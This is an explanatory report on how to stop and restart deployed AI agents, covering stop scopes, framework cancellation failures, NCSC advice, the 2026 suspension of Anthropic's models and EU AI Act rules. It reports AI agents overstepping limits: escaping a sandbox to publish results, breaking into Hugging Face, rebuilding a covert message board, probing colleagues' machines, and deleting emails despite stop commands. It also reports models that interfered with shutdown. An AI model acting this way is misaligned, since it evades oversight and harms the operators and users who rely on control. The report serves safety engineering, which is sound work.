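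Even if a stop worked in all ten of the retailer's drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. A new model, payment service or rota can also break a stop that worked last month, so the retailer should repeat the drill after any such change and include the newest person on the rota.

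## What has to be cut off for the system to halt

The duty manager's stop control has to block a refund somewhere between the model's decision and the customer's bank account. The refund passes through several systems on the way, and stopping one can leave the others running.

### The path of one refund

Suppose a customer claims that an €80 parcel never arrived. The provider's model reads the complaint and writes a request to refund €80. Cutting off the model at this point prevents further decisions, but the harness can still carry out any requests it has already received from the model.

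The harness reads the request and starts a tool, in this case a small program that calls the payment service. Shutting down the harness prevents it from starting more tools, but one that is already running may still finish. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tests in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and took effect every time.

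The tool logs in to the payment service with the agent's credential. Once the retailer revokes the credential, the service rejects new requests from any program that uses it, including a copy of the harness that the engineers have forgotten. The agent can still use its other credentials, for example to email customers that their money is coming. Some services issue temporary tokens that work until they expire, so the retailer should find out how long access can continue after a credential is revoked.

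The payment service queues the refunds it accepts. Freezing the queue blocks refunds that the agent requested before the stop, which revoking the credential does not do. Once the money has left the queue, the retailer cannot stop it.

The retailer should therefore work backwards from the payments, first freezing the queue, then revoking the credential, then shutting down the harness. If it stopped the model first, refunds already in the queue would still go out. One control can run all three steps, so the duty manager doesn't have to remember the order.

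### How much to stop

She also has to choose how much of the system to stop.

| Scope | What the stop ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A single refund or other tool call | The agent's next request, perhaps for the same refund |
| One session | The agent's work on one customer's complaint | Its work for other customers, and any tool the session has already started |
| One agent | All of its sessions | Other agents that have read its output |
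| A set of credentials | Every action that needs them, by any program | Actions under other credentials, and payments the service has already accepted |
| The retailer's account with the provider | All of the retailer's use of the provider's models | Tools already running, and agents that use another provider's model |
| All use of a model | Every customer's use of it through the provider | Copies on other people's computers |

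The retailer can make the first four stops itself and can ask the provider to suspend its account. Only the provider can withdraw a model from everyone. Stopping one session is enough if a single customer has persuaded the agent to do something odd. If many customers are getting wrong refunds, the duty manager should stop the whole agent, and if she can't tell which program is sending them, she should revoke the credential.

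The right scope for a halt is harder to find when agents pass work to one another. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a smart-home service. A planning agent produced a schedule with a corrupted entry, an assistant read the schedule and controlled a lamp at users' request, and a third agent ran two other devices without reading the schedule. In one set of tests, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

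Blocking the planner's output at that point achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. The assistant still sent 13 bad lamp commands, as many as when nobody intervened. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also cancelled all ten of the third agent's legitimate commands. The researchers' own system, Airlock, records which agent has read what. It stopped every bad lamp command without interrupting the third agent. Stopping the planner's whole team, including the assistant, worked equally well in this small example, but in a larger system staff would need such a record to know which agents to stop.

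The retailer could have the same problem if its refund agent gave a list of trusted customers to a second agent that issues vouchers. If the list was wrong, the second agent would keep sending vouchers to everyone on it even after the refund agent was stopped.

A stop can also fail if it leaves shared access in place. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they used shared credentials for a software repository to leave one another messages. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built another message board within two days. OpenAI had evidently not removed the agents' means of sending messages.

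### Immediate and controlled stops

Machine engineers have long distinguished between cutting a machine's power and bringing it to rest. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop and then removes it, according to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

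An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. *Stop Categories*, an engineering article, notes that the standards do not permit category 2 because a machine that still has power can hurt someone. It also warns that cutting the power can make a raised part fall, so a machine with such a part may need a mechanical brake. In an extreme case of the same problem, the air brakes on the train at Lac-Mégantic failed after firefighters shut off its engine.

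The software equivalent of a category 0 stop is to revoke the agent's credentials and kill its processes at once. In a category 1 stop, the harness would refuse new work, finish or undo the step in progress, and then revoke the agent's access. An agent that pauses but keeps its credentials has made only a category 2 stop, which is too weak for an emergency.

Suppose the agent sends the payment for each refund and then marks the order as refunded. If an immediate cut falls between these steps, the money goes out but the order doesn't show the refund, and an employee who picks up the complaint may pay it again. A controlled halt would let the harness mark the order before losing access. For some payments, a shop first reserves money on a customer's card and collects it later. A stop between those steps can leave the money reserved until somebody releases it.

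A cut during a database change may do less damage. Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent loses its connection partway through a transaction, the database normally discards the changes. But agents often split large jobs into many transactions. If an agent is correcting 10,000 orders in transactions of 500 and the cut comes during the thirteenth, 6,000 orders will have new values and 4,000 will have old ones. A controlled halt leaves the same problem unless the harness records where it stopped, so that engineers can finish or reverse the job.

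The choice depends on whether the remaining steps are harmless. Marking an order as refunded is harmless, so the retailer can allow time for it. If the agent is deleting orders, each further batch adds to the damage, so an immediate cut is better. The retailer should set a time limit on any controlled halt, because a faulty harness may never finish. A ten-second limit would cost about €330 on the busy sale day, when the agent was overpaying €2,000 a minute.

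The 1996 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, has since been replaced. It required the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing any means of releasing trapped people (ISO, 1996). These principles also suit software. The retailer's stop should override an automatic script that renews the agent's credential, but it should not prevent employees from correcting wrong refunds.

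Resetting the control must not itself restart the machine, only make a restart possible. ISO's diagram shows the two as separate steps. Software can easily break this rule. If the duty manager re-enables the credential after a stop, a harness that has been retrying failed payment requests all night may start making those payments within seconds. The retailer should therefore keep the queue frozen and the harness off after a reset until the head of payment risk orders a restart.

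Machine builders must fit emergency stops to nearly all machines, but they treat the stops as a backup to guards and safe design, which are supposed to prevent most injuries. Similarly, the cap on hourly refunds should limit the retailer's losses before anyone uses the stop.

### Telling the agent to stop

Typing "stop" to an agent is the easiest control to provide and the least reliable. Summer Yue, a Meta safety researcher, found this out at home in February 2026, when her agent deleted her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but began deleting messages when she connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger.

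Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop the agent. "I couldn’t stop it from my phone," she wrote on X on 23 February, in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* and quoted in Fortune (2026). TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records an attempt to delete them.

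Yue did not explain in her post why the commands from her phone failed. A harness may hold a new message until the current series of actions ends, or the model may receive the message and carry on anyway. In either case, a stop command sent as a message to the model is only a request. Going to the computer worked because she could act on the program running the agent, regardless of how the model handled her messages.

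In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the model must not be able to disable or get around the stop control. The retailer's agent, for example, should not have permission to change the duty manager's control or issue itself a new credential.

### The stop functions in agent frameworks

Many developers build their harness from an agent framework, which is ready-made software with functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent's work. These functions should be safer than sending the model a message because they act on the program and do not depend on the model's cooperation. But *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used open-source frameworks stops everything an operator would expect.

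Khan, an independent researcher, expected four things of a framework. While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, no action that needs control should take effect. A rejected action should never happen. An agent that resumes after a pause should not repeat what it has already done. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing further should take effect.

He tested each function with the smallest program that could show a failure, and defined failure before running it. The programs did not use an AI model, so erratic model behavior could not explain the results. Each tool logged its action when it took effect, which showed whether the action came too late.

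| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action ran after cancellation | Action ran after a timeout | Action repeated on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a timeout Khan added | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a timeout Khan added | No |
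| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Yes | Reported the timeout only after the action | Not tested |

The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks occurred when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. The framework stopped waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. Cancellation worked in Khan's tests of tools written so that Python could interrupt them. A developer can therefore break a working stop by changing how a tool runs, without editing the stop function.

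The approval failure is the most serious because the person making the decision cannot prevent it. Suppose the retailer requires approval for large refunds, and the model proposes a €900 refund and the cancellation of the customer's replacement order in the same turn. The framework pauses the refund branch and asks the duty manager for approval, while the other branch cancels the order. The manager rejects the refund because the claim looks false, but the customer has already lost the replacement.

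Reacting faster would not help, because in Khan's tests the parallel action took effect before the framework returned control to anyone who could answer the approval request. He ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval ran while the workflow was paused for it. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. Developers who use LangGraph could apparently avoid the fault by giving each approval its own step, though their workflows would run somewhat slower.

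A stop owner needs to know that a pause may leave part of the agent running, whether or not the framework's developers intended this. Defenders of the frameworks might argue that branches are meant to run in parallel, and that an approval covers only the action to which the developer attached it. Khan accepts that some of the behaviour may be deliberate, but argues that operators expect a pause to do more because of how the frameworks are described. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, uses the phrase "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow waits.

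### How often actions slip through, and a proposed repair

Khan then connected real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the approval failure. Actions took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. The share was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model proposed an important action together with another one, the action went through, and the shares differed because some models did this more often than others.

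Khan chose the tasks behind the 18% figure, and his test program placed the approval and the important action on parallel branches, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. He also examined simulated retail and airline customer service that other researchers had designed. In 71 sets of tool calls that included an important action, no model paired it with a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o proposed two or more important actions together in nine of its 52 sets. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that each needed two such actions, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. A retailer whose agent routinely issues a refund and changes an order should therefore expect the problem.

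His proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool call must pass through before it runs. It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides, and it blocks actions that a person has rejected, that the agent has already carried out, or that belong to a cancelled run. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks it from making the payment.

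With SoundGate in place, no action got through in any of the 1,200 runs. To check that SoundGate did not also block legitimate work, Khan ran 20 simulated customer-service conversations with immediate approval. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested and added about a thousandth of a second to each. The sample is small, and Khan was testing his own product, though he has published the code for others to check.

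SoundGate protects only the tools that developers route through it, so a tool they forget can act freely. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block each tool's network access except to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. SoundGate also can't recall a payment it has already released. If SoundGate crashes, every tool must wait, which protects the retailer's money but leaves its customers without service.

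### Cutting the network and the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this kind of outside control in interim advice published on 20 August 2026. It says organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately (quoted in Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). This may mean quickly restricting the agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model, as well as ending its process.

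Cutting off the agent's access to the model prevents it from choosing its next action, but a script it has already started can keep sending requests. Cutting off the network as well prevents the script from reaching the payment service, though the script can still alter files on its own machine. The retailer needs to be able to make both cuts and shut down the machine. It should also store the agent's logs elsewhere so they survive the stop.

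A company can restrict the network quickly only if it knows which connections the agent uses. The NCSC advises blocking all connections by default and allowing only those the agent needs. If the agent must use the open internet, its traffic can go through a proxy that requires a person to approve unusual connections. The NCSC describes four levels of restriction, from unlimited network access to a locally run model with no outside access. At the strictest level, no outside provider runs the model, so the company must be able to stop it.

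Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, so that operators can revoke its access without cutting off anyone else. If the refund agent shared a credential with the customer service team, revoking it would also prevent employees from paying refunds by hand. The proxy can add the credential to each request without showing it to the agent, so a copy of the agent running elsewhere would not have the credential it needs to pay refunds.

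Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should not rely only on the safeguards built into a model or framework, because agents or attackers may get round them. Agents may also find weaknesses in controls outside the model or framework, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. The agency expects formal guidance to replace this provisional advice.

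### The objection that no single switch exists

Sceptics of kill switches argue that a modern AI system can't be turned off from a single place, because several companies run its parts and a stop signal takes time to reach them all. In smart-home tests by Zhan and colleagues, 1% of control commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer.

The objection is correct that the system has no single point through which everything passes, but a stop owner needs only one control that sends orders to several places, a check that each order worked, and a list of what the control can't reach. The retailer's control could freeze the queue, revoke the credential, block the network and shut down the harness, then show her which of the four actions had worked. If one failed, the others might still end the harm.

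As the deployer, the retailer can halt everything that runs on its own machines or under its own credentials. It can't halt the provider's model for other customers and has no reason to. The provider can refuse requests from one account or withdraw a model from everyone, but it can't stop a script on the retailer's server or freeze the retailer's payments. Each needs the other's help for a complete stop only when the fault extends beyond what it controls.

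Neither can halt a copy of a model that someone else runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. If the retailer ran such a model itself, it could stop its own copy without calling anyone, but it could not stop the others. The developer can remove the download page and warn users, and a cloud company can close the account of anyone who misuses a copy. These measures may reduce the harm, but they leave other copies running.

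Information that another firm's agent has already read is also beyond the control of both companies, like money that has left the payment queue.

### Keeping essential work going

Once the agent is off, somebody has to do the part of its work that can't wait. The NCSC advised organisations in May to make sure their incident plans cover agent failures and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The retailer's plan should set out which complaints are urgent, who will handle them and how many those people can manage.

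Suppose 60 complaints arrive each hour overnight and six are urgent, perhaps because the retailer has charged someone twice for an expensive order. One trained employee who can handle ten an hour can deal with all the urgent complaints and four others. The remaining 50 an hour can wait, provided an automatic reply tells customers when to expect an answer.

After a stop at 3 a.m., 250 complaints would have built up by 8 a.m. A day team of ten could handle 100 an hour. If complaints kept arriving at 60 an hour, the team would clear the backlog in a little over six hours. A team of six could only keep up with the new complaints, and the pressure to restart the agent would grow all day.

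The night employee needs a list of open complaints that she can read when the harness is off. She also needs her own login to the payment service, because the duty manager has revoked the agent's. If the returns database might be at fault, she should check the courier's records before paying a large claim.

A second agent could take over instead, but it would need a separate credential, a way for the duty manager to stop it, and preferably a different model. A simple program that pays small refunds when the courier confirms a parcel is lost might be safer, since it would be easier to check.

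A small fallback is enough for the retailer because most of its customers can wait. An ambulance service that uses AI to sort emergency calls can't leave nine out of ten calls until morning, so its fallback has to handle every call from the first minute.

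## Who may restart the system, and on what evidence

Once the night team has taken over the urgent complaints, the head of payment risk has to decide when to restart the refund agent. Restarting too early can defeat the purpose of the stop. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after the alert of 5 July 2026, and its agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

### From the halt to the restart

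Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence, and none that fully specifies what a company must preserve. Chinese rules on human-like AI services come closest on preservation, requiring a provider that halts a service over a major security threat to store the records. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a model's weights and telemetry. Companies therefore have to write their own restart procedure. The one described here combines ordinary engineering practice with two cases from 2026.

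Before anyone repairs the refund agent, the on-call engineer should copy its logs, prompt, settings and queue of unpaid refunds, and record which version of the model it was using. She needs no permission for this, but only the head of payment risk should be able to approve deleting the copies. The retailer can't copy a model it rents, so it should ask the provider to keep that version available until the investigation ends.

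Meanwhile, the finance team can compare the payment ledger with the courier's records to find mistaken refunds. It should also check the messages the agent has sent and the records it has changed. If the agent emailed 40 customers promising refunds and never paid them, they will still expect the money. The head of finance should decide which mistakes to reverse, since asking an honest customer to return €80 may cost the retailer more than €80 in goodwill.

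The customer service manager should tell affected customers, and the company's lawyers should decide whether to notify a regulator. Neither has to wait for the engineers to find the cause. Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew who was responsible.

The engineers look for the cause and repair it, but someone else should test the repair, because the engineers are likely to test only the problems they had in mind. The tester can run the night's complaints through a copy of the repaired agent connected to a test account. She should also include some ordinary complaints, in case the agent now refuses valid claims.

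The head of payment risk then approves the agent's return one stage at a time. At first the agent might only recommend refunds for an employee to pay. Next it might pay up to 20 refunds an hour of at most €50 each, which would limit losses from any remaining fault to €1,000 an hour. The duty manager watches the agent more closely during these stages, perhaps with an alert at €2,000 of unexplained refunds instead of €6,000, and may stop it again without asking for approval.

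Giving the restart decision to someone other than the duty manager shields the manager from colleagues impatient to restart. It also guards against bias in the other direction, because a person who ordered an unpopular stop may look for reasons to prolong it. The engineer who repaired the agent also has a stake in the decision.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to restart two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on terms it did not control. It had released both on 9 June 2026, and they used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

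Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model.

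An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* also reports the 90 minutes and cites a company spokesperson as saying there was a deadline, so the figure may come mainly from Anthropic.

The models were still available when the 90 minutes ran out. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The halt therefore took effect as much as nine hours after the phone call and roughly a day after Amazon raised the problem.

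The order was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the rule took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

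### The dispute over the grounds

The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter did not explain the specific concern. Officials also claimed to the press that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued its order to Anthropic if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

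Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. It also argued that no company can make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing models over one narrow gap would halt nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but her view counts for more than the company's own.

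An administration official partly answered these objections by saying that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. That could justify caution even if the demonstration was harmless, but the government has published no evidence that the gap could have become dangerous.

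### How the models came back

Commerce reopened access to Mythos 5 first, while Fable 5 stayed off. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

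Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It reopened its own services first, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

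According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the tests do little to explain why the model had to be withdrawn on 12 June but could return on 1 July.

Anthropic also set up a programme for outside researchers to report new bypasses and said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when the two sides were arguing about how serious a bypass was.

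### A broad stop and late conditions

Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost the models too. A stop can only be as narrow as the controls available when it is ordered. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality. The first stage of the return avoided that problem because Anthropic could restore access to whole organisations without checking each employee's passport. The retailer should find out in advance which groups it can separate. If it can't switch off refunds for Europe alone, a fault in the European returns data will delay refunds everywhere.

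While the models were off, Anthropic and the government agreed on the conditions for turning them back on. If the June letter did not explain the concern, the company could hardly have learned from it what repair would be enough. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

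Cooperation on future models has little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to restore. A company whose best product is offline can't easily refuse such terms, even if it thinks they are unreasonable. Customers also had no way of knowing how long the outage would last. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

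Lutnick signed both the order and its withdrawal, and the centre that tested the new safeguards belongs to his department. Perez proposes that an emergency order should give reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. Affected companies could also seek a prompt review. Some conditions have to wait for the investigation, because nobody could have specified the new classifier before the weakness was known. But the government could have decided beforehand who would judge the repair and how soon they would have to report.

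### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had an easier restart in 2026 because the only users waiting were its own employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that works on a task unsupervised for very long periods. The company gave some employees access, saw behaviour that its earlier tests had missed, and paused the model's use.

In one incident, the model was instructed to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors on the same problem had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so pausing the model could not reverse the disclosure.

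OpenAI built new tests from these incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole series of actions, not just each one alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the employee using the model, who may let the session continue if the alarm was false. That employee knows the task best but also wants it finished, so after a serious alert, having someone else approve the restart would be safer.

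To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding agent with an unnecessary option. In another, it explored other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without good reason. It also issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out.

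OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the misses, though "low severity" seems too mild a rating for at least two of them. The attempts to enter colleagues' machines failed, and the kill command did no damage only because it never ran. Whoever decides whether to restart the system should consider what an action would have done if it had succeeded.

The replays are also limited evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same bad action each time, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the company could not recreate the original conditions exactly. If a repaired model still misbehaved in one replay out of ten, a tester who ran a single replay would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, and would need 29 replays to reduce that chance below 5%.

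OpenAI then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and has since adjusted them to interrupt employees less often. Such adjustments need their own approval because they can gradually weaken the safeguards that justified the restart.

### A minimum set of restart conditions

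A company can write down most of its restart conditions before anything goes wrong. The following minimum is a synthesis drawn from these cases and the gaps Perez identified, and is not a published standard:

- A named person, who is neither the stop owner nor an author of the repair, approves the restart in writing.
- The logs, the settings and a record of the model version are stored where neither the agent nor the repair team can change them.
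- Someone has reversed, compensated for or knowingly accepted each harmful effect found so far, and has told the people affected.
- The engineers can explain the cause, or the system returns without the permission that allowed the harm.
- A tester from outside the repair team has replayed the incident repeatedly, checked ordinary work and listed every failure that remains.
- The stop control has worked in a test since the repair, and resetting it does not itself restart the system.
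- Each approval covers one stage, with closer monitoring, a review date and a trigger for stopping again.

An ambulance service may have to restart its system before meeting all of these conditions if the fallback is putting patients at greater risk. The person who approves the restart should record which conditions are unmet, have a human dispatcher check the system's rankings, and set a deadline within hours for meeting the remaining conditions.

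## What AI laws and bills require

In almost every jurisdiction, a company that names a stop owner, times its drills and writes down its restart conditions does more than AI law requires. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies, mostly from the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. His count included a public authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build a means of halting into the system.

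Only three of the seven act on a running system: Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the EU AI Act and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four (two sets of Chinese rules, a second Korean act and a Californian law on labelling) act on a service or on a customer's right to use a system. Under such a rule, for example, a regulator might close a chatbot to the public while the model behind it kept running in other products.

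Perez's count leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, so it understates how often the law can stop an AI system. But he included the second Korean act only because an order to stop breaking the act's safety rules might force a company to stop offering its system.

The table compares the main instruments, including some voluntary guidance and two American bills that are not law.

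| Instrument | Must a stop exist? | Must someone be named? | Time limit for the halt | Who may order it | Rule on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Overseers, but no single stop owner | None in minutes or hours | The overseer or deployer; national authorities can require withdrawal or recall | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No | None | The European Commission, by a request backed by fines | None |
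| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | No, though a minister may recommend one | No | None | The head of any central government agency | None |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Not expressly | No | "Promptly" | The developer or provider; a state agency | None, though the agency may require a reassessment |
| China, rules on human-like AI services | Not expressly | No | None | The provider; regulators | None |
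| California, AI Transparency Act | No | No | 96 hours to revoke a licence | The provider; a court can enforce it | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Yes | Someone must have the responsibility | None | The organisation | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (guidance) | No | No | None | The organisation | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Yes | No | None in hours | The Secretary of Homeland Security | None |
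| PAUSE Act (California bill, not enacted) | Yes, for companion chatbots | No | None | Nobody; certain messages trigger it | A human moderator must review the conversation |

### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Most of the EU AI Act's stop rules apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI for listed uses in which mistakes could harm people's health, safety or rights. The list includes AI that ranks emergency calls, but probably not a refund agent. If an ambulance service buys a call-ranking system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer.

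The current text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about how good the stop has to be. Perez adds that the provider must assess its oversight measures in the system's technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, also recommends limits that the system cannot override.

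The Act does not define a safe state. For the ambulance service, it would presumably mean human dispatchers ranking every call, which the software company cannot arrange. Even if the company supplies a stop button that works, callers might still wait if too few dispatchers are on shift.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the ambulance service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. This comes close to requiring a stop owner, since an overseer who needs a manager's permission to halt the system arguably lacks the necessary authority. But the ambulance service could apparently comply while having six overseers on a shift and no agreement about which of them decides. The article also does not prevent a manager from overruling them.

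The ambulance service must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This threshold is fairly low, since the service does not need proof. Perez objects that deployers decide for themselves whether the threshold is met, and that they monitor the system using instructions the provider wrote. If the instructions don't mention that the system misjudges calls from children, for example, the ambulance service might not think to check.

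Once the ambulance service has reason for concern, it must inform the provider and the national authority "without undue delay", but the article sets no specific time limit for the suspension. The rule is stricter for police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images. If a judge or other authority refuses permission, they must stop "with immediate effect" and delete the data.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think, after the sale, that its system breaks the Act's rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This duty depends on a breach of the rules rather than on danger to callers, and the provider may be able to choose a correction that leaves the system running. If the provider learns that the system is dangerous, it must also investigate the causes at once with the deployer that reported the problem,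 and inform the authorities.

### How EU authorities can intervene

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that suspects an AI system is dangerous evaluates it. If the system breaks the AI Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system.

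Fifteen working days is three weeks, and the evaluation takes additional time. The authority may set a shorter period, but the procedure is meant for taking unsafe products off the market. In the meantime, callers would depend on the ambulance service itself to suspend the system.

If a system complies with every rule but is still dangerous, Article 82, which Perez quotes, obliges the authority to require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, within a period that the authority may set. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, authorities can also restrict or recall a system over formal failings, such as a missing CE mark or missing technical documentation, if the provider does not correct them. If one EU country's measure against a system that breaks the rules proves justified, the other countries must restrict the system too.

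These powers indirectly cover running systems, because the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that deployers already have. But Perez points out that no public authority is allowed to use the stop button that Article 14 requires.

He also finds that the Act links the companies and authorities mainly through notices. The ambulance service informs the provider, and a provider that takes corrective action informs its distributors and other deployers. A provider that learns of a serious incident has up to 15 days to report it, or up to 10 if someone has died and 2 for a widespread infringement. The Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

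The duties can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. If the ambulance service put its own name on the software, it would legally become the provider. The company that still ran the model would mainly owe it cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez notes that the two can allocate the duties differently by contract. The ambulance service would be wise to do this before rebranding the software.

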